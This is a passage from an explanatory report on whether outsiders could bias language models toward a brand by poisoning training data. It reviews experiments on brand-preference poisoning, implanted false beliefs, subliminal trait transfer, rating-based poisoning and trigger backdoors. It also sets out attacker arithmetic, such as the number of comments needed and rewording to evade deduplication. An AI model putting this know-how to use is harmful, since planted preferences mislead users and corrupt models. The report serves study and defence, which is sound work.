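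*Anti-AI in the Wild* also checked whether real web pages had entered a released dataset. Reddit users had disclosed eight web addresses that supposedly served generated text to crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of such text from three of them, all run by developers of the tools that served it. It stored none from the other five. The reasons included a block on AI crawlers and content that appeared only after a browser ran the page's scripts. One of the five had no record in Common Crawl, so putting text on a public website doesn't guarantee that a crawler will collect it.

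Only one of the three captured sites had been in Common Crawl early enough to appear in the released FineWeb dataset. It ran Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two of the crawls that make up FineWeb had captured 36 of the maze's pages. The researchers scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's to the second. That rate, 2.8%, is close to the 3.0% the researchers had predicted using their copy of the FineWeb pipeline. A single page is a small sample, but it shows that text from an outsider's site, even nonsense, can get into a dataset that developers use.

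The developer put the maze on their own website, so they didn't need anyone else's permission. Neither study traced a planted comment from a live site into a released dataset.

### Are Wikipedia and Reddit better targets?

Anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, a sentence on Wikipedia doesn't count for more than a sentence elsewhere, though a manipulator might expect it to, because both sites have a reputation as favourite sources of training text. According to *SwaFlow*, English Wikipedia supplies 0.04% of the tokens in the mix. Common Crawl supplies 76%, scientific PDFs 14% and code 7%, and most of the rest comes from mathematics and physics sources.

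The mix also doesn't repeat Wikipedia more often than other text. A training run of two trillion tokens would use about 30% of the Wikipedia text and 32% of the Common Crawl text, so a sentence about HP on Wikipedia has about the same weight as the same sentence on any other page that survives curation. If Wikipedia's volunteer editors leave the sentence alone, it does have the advantage of being in a source that the developers deliberately included. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues mentions earlier work on timing edits so that a dataset captures them before anyone reverts them.

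Some pages get extra weight. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 model goes through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, which *Olmo 3* calls midtraining. A high-quality subset of Common Crawl supplies 22.5% of that stage's text, so a planted comment on a page in that subset could be in both stages.

Some developers get Reddit's content through licensing contracts. Fortune (2024) reported a May 2024 deal that lets OpenAI train on Reddit's content and display it in its products. According to Reddit's financial filings, cited in Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, the licensing contracts it signed in January 2024 are worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Reddit's "other revenue", which is mostly from licensing but includes some products sold to users, was $140 million in 2025 and $130 million in the first nine months of 2026.

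Under such a deal, text can reach the developer directly, even if no public crawler saved the page. The manipulator's main obstacles would then be Reddit's moderators and the developer's filters. But the size of a payment doesn't reveal how much Reddit text goes into a model or how often the model is trained on it. Some of the money is for retrieval, which means showing recent posts in answers. Reddit also has a commercial interest in producing more of this text. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Reddit has proposed a deal in which Google would encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums, partly to generate content for future training.

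### What the largest developers disclose

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, GPTBot, material from partners, some users' conversations and text written by earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives a similar list, with ClaudeBot as the crawler. Both companies put the total at more than ten trillion tokens of text. An outsider's text can therefore reach both models through Common Crawl, but neither company says what share of its data comes from there.

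Google relies much more on its own crawling. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and refers readers to a list of the company's crawlers. According to a 2025 ruling in the US antitrust case against Google, quoted by the search consultant Marie Haynes, Google pretrains Gemini on its "Google Common Corpus", which consists of documents that the search crawler Googlebot has visited in the last few months. Haynes says that this corpus supplies most of Gemini's training data and Common Crawl only some of it. A page missing from Common Crawl could therefore still enter Gemini's training data if Googlebot visits it.

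Google may also give authoritative pages more weight in training. Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025) gives a secondhand account of a Google engineer's testimony about this and about using search signals. If Gemini's training still works this way, a favourable review of an HP printer in a respected magazine would count for more than the same words in a comment under a blog post. HalfLife cannot represent this, since it estimates only whether a document is included.

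A site's owner can also keep a comment out of training without reading it. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their crawlers respect instructions not to collect a site's pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Google removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out, according to a document shown in court and reported by Bloomberg, which Pixel Envy cites in *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*. A comment on one of those publishers' sites would have been removed along with the article.

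The summaries don't show which sites matter most. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the EU's template calls for the top 10% of the domain names that a developer crawled. OpenAI instead gives categories such as "community and general-interest sites", and Anthropic and Google are about as vague. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the summaries, gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C. Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model, got an A. In AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, the evaluators criticize Anthropic for describing no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl.

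An agency promoting HP therefore can't calculate its chance of reaching ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as Graf and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Their figure could be too high or too low for any of the three. The secrecy probably protects the large developers a little, because a manipulator can't test planted text against filters outsiders can't see. Graf and colleagues warn that developers who publish their data and tools give up that protection, although they failed to exploit Olmo 3's public filters themselves by rewording comments.

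## What happened when researchers planted a preference between brands?

Planted text can give a base model a preference between two brands, but the two teams that tested this in pretraining got different results after post-training. Zhang and colleagues still found the preference after SFT and DPO. Graf and colleagues found that SFT alone removed most of it, especially in their larger models. Neither team measured whether a model would recommend the brand to someone who hadn't mentioned it.

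### A hundred planted beliefs in one model

In the 2024 test, the first of its kind, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of short dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side. Fifty of the comparisons were between competing products, such as Fitbit and Garmin, and the researchers chose the favoured product at random. The other fifty concerned facts, and the assistant always got them wrong, for instance by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

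For each pair of brands, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each brand. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data with the favoured answer and kept 10 for testing. A model trained on text about Citroën's roadside assistance, for example, was tested on new questions about Citroën and Renault, but never on a new pair of brands. After SFT and DPO, the researchers checked which of the two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability.

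The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for products as well as facts. Zhang and colleagues give no exact figures for the increase, but the scale of their bar chart ends at 25 percentage points, so the largest increases were probably around 20 points. In one of the paper's few sample answers, the finished 7B model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states to match. In another, a 7B model that had not yet been post-trained was asked whether Epson printers were more suitable than HP's for high-volume printing, and argued for HP. The paper includes no sample of a finished model favouring a brand.

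The 0.1% probably covered all 100 pairs together. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided it, but they count seven poisoning settings in total, and their other attacks account for six. That leaves a single setting for the planted beliefs. If the pairs had equal shares, each one received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. A preference for one brand may thus have needed far less text than the headline rate suggests. (Their paper also reports that poisoning can persist at a total rate of 0.001%, but that result is for the backdoor that produces gibberish. They didn't repeat the brand test at lower rates.)

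### Three brand pairs at three poison rates

Graf and colleagues reused three of the pairs, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna, and planted only one pair in each model. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights and were trained on about 40 tokens of web text per weight (52 billion tokens for the largest). The researchers wrote the planted questions and answers by hand, using 40 texts per pair for training and keeping 20 for testing. They then applied SFT with the chat and safety examples from Olmo 3's post-training data, but did not use DPO.

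A clean model favours the chosen brand in just over half of the test questions. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
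| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the 1.3B base model, the highest poisoning rate raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%. A hundredth of that rate still produced more than half of the increase. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then removed most of the increase at every poisoning rate.

It's hard to tell whether the remaining two or three points are real. The test had 60 questions, 20 for each of three pairs, so one changed answer would shift the result by 1.7 points. More poison also didn't leave a larger remainder in the two biggest models. All fifteen SFT figures are positive, which suggests some lasting effect. But the three figures in each row use the same clean model as their baseline, so an unusually low score for that model would raise all three.

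These results are for texts labelled "User" and "Assistant", which would look odd in a comment section and which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried texts labelled "Q" and "A", and texts with no labels. At the 0.1% rate, both shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points at every size. After SFT, the 1.3B model, the closest in size to a usable assistant, kept a shift of 2.2 points from the Q and A texts. The unlabelled texts, which most resemble ordinary comments, had no detectable effect on it (-0.3 points). In the 65M model, the unlabelled texts had the largest remaining effect, 9 points.

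### How often did the models read each text?

Forty texts of about 50 tokens each come to only 2,000 tokens, so the models must have read each one many times. At the lowest rate, the 1.3B model's training data contained:

52 billion × 0.001% = 520,000 tokens of poison

520,000 ÷ 40 texts ÷ 50 tokens ≈ 260 copies of each text

At the 0.1% rate, the same model processed each text about 26,000 times during training. The 65M model, which was trained on much less data, processed each one only about 13 times at the lowest rate. This may partly explain why the lowest rate affected the larger base models so much more. By the same calculation, Zhang and colleagues' models processed each planted dialogue about 500 times.

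A filter that removed duplicate passages, as the one for Olmo 3's dataset might, would leave one copy of each text. The 1.3B model would then train on 2,000 tokens of poison, or one token in 26 million. That is 1/260 of the lowest rate anyone tested for brands.

The manipulator could get around that by wording every comment differently. Matching the lowest rate for the 1.3B model would take about 10,400 different comments, which Graf and colleagues point out a language model could write. Nobody has shown whether that many different comments would shift a preference more or less than 40 comments repeated 260 times. Varied text might work better, because the model couldn't just memorize a few sentences.

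### Why did the preference last in one study and fade in the other?

The amount of poisoned data doesn't explain the difference. If Zhang and colleagues split their budget equally, the poisoned data for each pair made up about the same share of the training data as it did at Graf and colleagues' lowest rate. At the highest rate, Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model was trained on about fifty times as many planted tokens per pair as Zhang and colleagues' models, and still kept only 2.6 points.

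Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two teams' results either. Both trained models with roughly 600 to 700 million weights and models with 1 to 1.3 billion. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that larger models lose more of the preference, so little of it would remain at 7 billion weights, but Zhang and colleagues report a lasting bias in larger models too. DPO can't have removed the preference from Graf and colleagues' models, because only Zhang and colleagues used it.

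The format of the poison is a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues spread their dialogues over the chat formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format of the finished assistant. A model that has seen the same preference in five formats may be more likely to apply it in a sixth. Graf and colleagues used one format for each model's poison. They tested each base model in that format but tested the finished models in a new chat format, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of format, with the preference still present in the weights. Testing the base models in the chat format would help separate the effect of the format from a real loss of the preference, but they don't report such a test.

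The post-training data also differed. Zhang and colleagues used two older public collections of helpful and harmless answers, and Graf and colleagues used examples prepared for Olmo 3. Newer or more extensive post-training might overwrite more of what a model learned earlier, which would make manipulation harder, but no experiment has varied the post-training data while keeping the poison the same.

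The two teams' figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 product pairs, so their result depends less on the quirks of any one brand. They published no scores for their base models, so readers can't calculate how much of the original preference survived. They also counted any measurable effect after post-training as persistent, and by that standard the two or three points in the 1.3B model might count too.

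### Favouring HP over Epson is not the same as recommending HP

Some customers ask "HP or Epson?", and for them the test in both studies is fairly close to real use. If a customer asks more openly which printer to buy, the manipulator's task is harder, because HP has to beat Brother and every other brand the model knows. DPO may also shift the choice toward a different kind of brand, as Parikh's tests with browsers and running shoes suggest. A 19-point shift in the two-brand comparison might produce a much smaller shift in open recommendations, or none.

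Both studies also used small models with short training runs. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model averaged 51% on standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. The assistants that people ask for shopping advice have had far more training, both to produce the base model and afterward.

### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Experiments show that beliefs implanted in later stages of training can be quite robust. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on generated documents that treat some claim as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used this method on 25 facts, with a separate model for each. A language model generated 10,000 documents per fact, including news articles, textbook passages and commentary, and the researchers trained each model on its documents once.

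The resulting beliefs withstood a user's objections over several turns better than beliefs supplied in the prompt. If a preference for HP behaved the same way, a customer couldn't remove it just by asking whether the assistant was sure.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the effectiveness of such documents depends mostly on whether they agree with one another and clearly reinforce the claim, and much less on whether they are realistic. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, did little to change how strongly the training instilled the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat. Claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, but the claim that HP makes better printers than Epson doesn't contradict such knowledge.

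The result is different when the claims are in the prompt, where Chu and Hou's invented skincare brands gained a great deal by claiming dermatologists' support. A company trying to influence training might gain more from thousands of pages that agree than from a few prestigious endorsements. It would also have to keep its message consistent, while competitors and critics published their own pages.

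The experiment also used a training stage that contained only the 10,000 documents. On the web, they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and post-training would follow. Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on more text, is closer to the situation an outsider would face. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that poisoned text at this stage can overwrite a model's internal representation of a fact. But that study concerned false facts, and a brand preference has no single correct answer for the planted text to replace.

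### Can data that never mentions a brand plant a preference for it?

Data planted in post-training can promote something without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait. In the standard example, described in Syla and Li's (2026) notes on the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

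The original experiments, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, worked reliably only when the teacher and the student had the same base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the strength of the transfer depended on the animal, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, number sequences may pose little risk to a developer that trains all of a model's weights.

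Two newer methods work across different base models. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, wrote no new data at all. They selected pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, the kind developers use for DPO. For a hidden instruction such as "You really love owls", they gave each pair a score (P is the probability a model assigns to an answer):

score = [log P(better answer, with the instruction) − log P(worse answer, with the instruction)] − [log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)]

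A high score means that the instruction makes the model favour the better answer more strongly. The researchers removed pairs directly related to the target, kept the highest-scoring of the rest and trained other models on them without the instruction. Those models then behaved somewhat as if they had received the instruction. Syla and Li explain that each pair pushes the model very slightly towards loving owls, and that thousands of these pushes add up. The experiment with Olmo 3 7B and four other models in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used the same selection method.

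The other method gives the best evidence that hidden data can change answers to open-ended questions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to be concise and to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, then had it answer ordinary requests like converting a temperature. They deleted every answer that referred to the target or showed detectable sympathy for it. They then tested the students on 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___", without giving options to choose from.

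| Student model | Answers naming Reagan | Answers naming Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The same models named neither target after training on clean data. The results vary so much that a manipulator couldn't predict the outcome for a particular model and target, but some of the effects are much larger than those in the pretraining experiments.

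However, these models were trained entirely on poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The kind of request also mattered. With 5,000 examples, a student trained on answers to open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for one trained on answers to moderately open-ended requests. None of the targets was a commercial brand, and naming a favourite president is very different from recommending a printer, although the method doesn't obviously depend on the subject.

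### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers train their models on users' ratings of answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who can only write prompts and rate the replies could plant a claim in such a model. They mostly used Zephyr, a 7B model, and tried to train it to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker's ratings made up a tenth of the 2,000 training examples.

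When the model had to choose between two statements, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time after it, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. But when the researchers asked "What is a wag?", the model gave its original answer. This held with up to 5,000 examples and with up to 40% of the examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of the open-ended answers.

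This is a good reason to be cautious about the pretraining studies, which also made models choose between two prepared answers. A model can choose a planted claim in most of these tests and still almost never include it in the text users read.

The same attack worked much better on programming habits. With 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new concept. A preference for HP looks more like the programming case, since models already recommend HP to some people. An unknown printer company would be closer to the wag. The researchers didn't test either kind of brand.

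Hillel and colleagues' main experiments used a training method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, another training method, the forced-choice figure was only about 11%, and 5% of open answers contained the false claim. The forced-choice figures suggest that DPO was considerably less vulnerable, although the researchers call the two methods' effects comparable.

They also found that success in planting fake financial news depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered instead. The experiments differ too much to tell which result would apply to a brand, and the answer matters a lot to an attacker whose votes are a tiny fraction of the total.

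### Who could reach each stage?

Anthropic notes that anyone who publishes text online might get it into a model's pretraining data. This also applies to continued pretraining if the new text comes from the web. A printer company's text would also be most diluted at these two stages.

The data for SFT and DPO is much harder to reach. The developer's own staff, contractors who write or rate answers, and companies that supply datasets are best placed to plant something there. Whoever controls the model that generates or judges the answers could do it too. An insider using a method like Aden-Ali and colleagues' wouldn't need to write any suspicious examples, because the method only chooses which existing pairs to keep.

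Almost anyone with an account can submit ratings that the developer might train on. But an attacker's ratings could be outweighed by those of millions of other users, and the developer could ignore ratings from accounts with unusual activity. The attacker also can't control which ratings the developer selects.

An outsider could also publish a free instruction dataset and hope that developers download it. The method in *Phantom Transfer* would suit this approach because its examples look like ordinary short answers. A large lab that mixes many sources would dilute the poisoned data, and dilution reduced the effect in those experiments. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on a single downloaded dataset would be much more vulnerable, though fewer customers would probably ask its assistant about printers.

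## Does the amount of text needed grow with the model?

Planting a backdoor in a larger model apparently doesn't take more text. The same 250 documents worked on models of every size in the main experiment, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. This is less certain for a preference between brands, because planted praise for HP has to compete with everything else people have written about printers.

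If success depends on the share of the training data that a manipulator supplies, they have to plant more text as the training set grows. If it depends on the number of planted documents, the same number is enough however much clean text the developer adds. A bigger crawl would then help the manipulator, because it collects text from more places where they could have planted it. Zhang and colleagues can't tell from their experiments which is true, because they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens.

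### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two possibilities against each other. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

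Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish after it. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

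The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 600M model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. It also appeared at a similar stage of training, after the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra dilution. Two further experiments kept the model the same. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and this hundredfold difference had little effect. For backdoors, then, there is strong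 evidence that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data.

Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and its success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, though they had too few runs to say why. In a small test, post-training with supervised fine-tuning also removed their pretraining backdoors. The experiments therefore show that 250 documents can change a base model, but not that the change would remain in a finished assistant.

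### Longer training runs and harder behaviours

The largest training set in those experiments had 260 billion tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic trained GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on over ten trillion, the only range they give in the training summaries they publish under EU law. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) came much closer to that length, planting backdoors in French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One trigger made the models switch to French and another to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples, and the models read each sample once.

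The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 98% to 99% of the time in the other two. A backdoor can therefore work even when its samples are mixed into trillions of tokens. But Godey and colleagues didn't test fewer than 25,600 samples, which is about a hundred times as many as 250, so it is still an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would be enough for a commercial model.

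The number of documents needed also depends on what the manipulator wants the model to learn. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complicated backdoor than the gibberish one. When they cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, the backdoor's success rate after post-training fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The smaller amount was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

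Research on memorization supports the idea that a text's share of the training data matters. *Hubble* (2025) compared models with 1 and 8 billion weights, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. It inserted the same passages into both training sets, and the models trained on the larger set memorized them less well because the passages were more diluted. This doesn't contradict the backdoor results, because reproducing a particular passage is a different task from learning a single rule from 250 examples. A planted preference is probably more like the rule, since a printer company doesn't need the model to repeat any comment word for word.

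### A brand name has competition

In a backdoor experiment, the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it. Adding another trillion tokens of clean text therefore gives the model no examples of the trigger followed by anything else.

HP's name appears all over the web, and an honest review that praises Epson counteracts a planted sentence that praises HP. Clean text about gardening has little effect on which printer a model recommends. The effect of planted text may therefore depend on its share of the text about the subject, which could be far higher than its share of all the training data.

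*Layer of Truth* measured how the share of false statements in training data affects a model's answers. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and trained them further on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some statements gave the correct answer (the cheetah) and the rest gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger). When a tenth of the statements were wrong, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. They gave it 27% to 33% of the time when half were wrong, and more than 55% of the time when at least nine tenths were wrong. Model size made much less difference than the proportion of wrong statements.

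In this experiment, a tenth of the data meant a tenth of all statements about those facts, because the training text contained nothing else. To match that share for HP and Epson, a manipulator would have to write one in every ten passages comparing them. Even at that level, the experiment produced few planted answers, and an unpoisoned model might have given some of those by mistake.

A preference between printers may be easier to shift than a fact such as which land animal is fastest, because reviewers disagree about printers and nearly everyone agrees about the animal. Suppose a training set contains 50,000 passages favouring HP and 50,000 favouring Epson, and the model's preference follows the balance between them. Adding 10,000 passages for HP would raise HP's share from 50% to 54.5%, which could be worth a lot of money. But the model's preference may not change so gradually. In *Layer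 of Truth*, preferences often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped suddenly, so a small campaign could achieve nothing instead of a small gain.

A medical study is often cited as evidence that very little misinformation is enough to affect a model's output. Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone published it in Nature Medicine in January 2025. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, the team trained a model on data that was 0.001% medical misinformation. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests didn't change.

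This is relevant to brands because false medical claims compete with a lot of accurate medical writing. But most training text isn't about medicine, so the planted articles must have made up much more than 0.001% of the text on the subjects they covered. The result also doesn't show whether the same number of articles would have the same effect in a training set ten times as large.

### Count and share in the brand experiments

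Graf and colleagues' brand experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of the number of planted tokens and their share of the training text, though they weren't designed for it. The 65M and 709M models were each trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the larger one was trained on about eleven times as much text. The table compares the two models at matching numbers of planted tokens and shows how many percentage points each one's preference shifted.

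| Model | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Shift in the base model | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

In the base models, the shift in recommendations depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than its share of the training data. The larger model presumably saw about eleven times as much ordinary text about the brands, yet the same amount of poisoned text shifted its recommendations about as much as the smaller model's. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary text about a well-known brand protects it from poisoning.

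It isn't decisive, though. The larger model may have learned more from each planted text, which would hide the effect of dilution. The "User" and "Assistant" labels on the planted texts may also have worked partly as a trigger, because Graf and colleagues tested the base models with the same labels.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same amount of poisoned text had less effect on the larger model, which showed almost no preference even at the highest poison rate. For an attacker trying to bias a finished assistant, making the bias last through post-training may be harder than supplying enough text.

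A fine-tuning test in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows that a fact's share of the training text can't by itself explain what a model learns. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on documents about 40 false facts, so each fact made up a fortieth of the text regardless of how many documents it had. The model's belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. A manipulator with no competition might gain little by writing thousands of pages.

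### When clean text makes the poison stronger

Clean text can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences in response to prompts from a user called Michael. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after being fine-tuned on these sequences alone. When they added 100,000 ordinary number sequences written for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

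Extra training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned sequences alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned sequences produced at most 4% German. The effect also appeared without hidden signals in numbers. With 600 examples of archaic bird names, the model rarely adopted a 19th-century persona for Michael, but with 20,000 modern bird names added, it did so in 71.9% of answers.

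Clarke and colleagues think that clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple formula for how much of the behaviour the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

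Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behaviour to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

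The experiments mostly fit this account. The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and also when they replaced all the clean number sequences with general instructions. The model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, even with 100,000 clean ones, so a minimum count still applied. At very low poison rates, adding more clean data weakened the effect again.

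This is unlikely to help a company that wants models to prefer its printers in general, because its planted text has no trigger. It could even narrow the preference. If every planted comment praising HP is about working from home, and the clean text about printers doesn't favour HP, the model might learn to prefer HP only for home offices. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in fine-tuning but haven't tested it in pretraining.

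### What would a run of 15 trillion tokens require?

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. If the share matters, the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested for brands works out as:

15 trillion × 0.001% = 150 million tokens

150 million ÷ 50 tokens per comment = 3 million comments

All of those comments would have to survive curation. If the number of documents matters rather than the amount of text, a few hundred might be enough. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, about the length of 34 comments. The table converts the documents to comments both by number and by length, then uses the 4% survival rate for comments to estimate how many a manipulator would have to post.

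| What matters | Planted tokens | Comments in the training data | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of 0.001% | 150 million | 3 million | 76 million |
| The number of tokens in 250 long documents | 420,000 | 8,400 | 210,000 |
| The number of documents, whatever their length | 12,500 | 250 | 6,300 |

The highest figure is 12,000 times the lowest, and neither is a reliable estimate for HP. The 0.001% rate is the lowest that the brand experiments tried, so a lower rate might also work. The 250-document figure is for making base models produce gibberish, which may take a different amount of text than making a model recommend a brand.

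It is also unclear whether to measure the amount of text in documents or tokens. Souly and colleagues found that each poisoned sample had less effect when they packed many into the same training step. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, many short comments scattered through the data might have more effect than a few long documents with the same total number of tokens, although each short comment gives the model less to learn from.

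An agency could publish product reviews on its own sites instead of relying on comments. A document of 1,680 tokens is about 1,250 words, the length of a detailed review, and writing 250 of them would be a modest job. Curation might still remove most of them.

### Little-known brands and small languages

If competing text matters, a new printer company should be easier to promote than HP. If the training data contains only 20 passages about the company, a manipulator who adds another 20 will have written half of the total. The company's name would also behave somewhat like a trigger because it appears almost nowhere else, so a small number of documents might be enough, as in the backdoor experiments.

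That advantage applies mainly when a customer already knows the company's name and asks whether its printers are any good. When the customer asks "Which printer should I buy?", the model has to produce the name itself, in preference to HP, Epson and Brother. Hillel and colleagues saw a similar problem in their experiments with an invented animal, where the model often chose the false claim from two options but didn't state it unprompted. A little-known category may be more useful to a manipulator than a little-known brand, because the web has few competing answers to a question about, for example, a rare type of industrial label printer.

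Obscure topics may have less competing text, but that may not make a model's answers about them easier to change. In *Layer of Truth*, the models' answers shifted more on familiar, concrete facts than on specialized ones, even though the researchers exposed the models to both in the same way.

Godey and colleagues planted something close to an unknown brand when they added 130 entries about made-up facts and entities to their pretraining data, but they left analyzing what the models learned to later work. Graf and colleagues planted English texts about famous companies, so they haven't tested their suggestion about small languages either.

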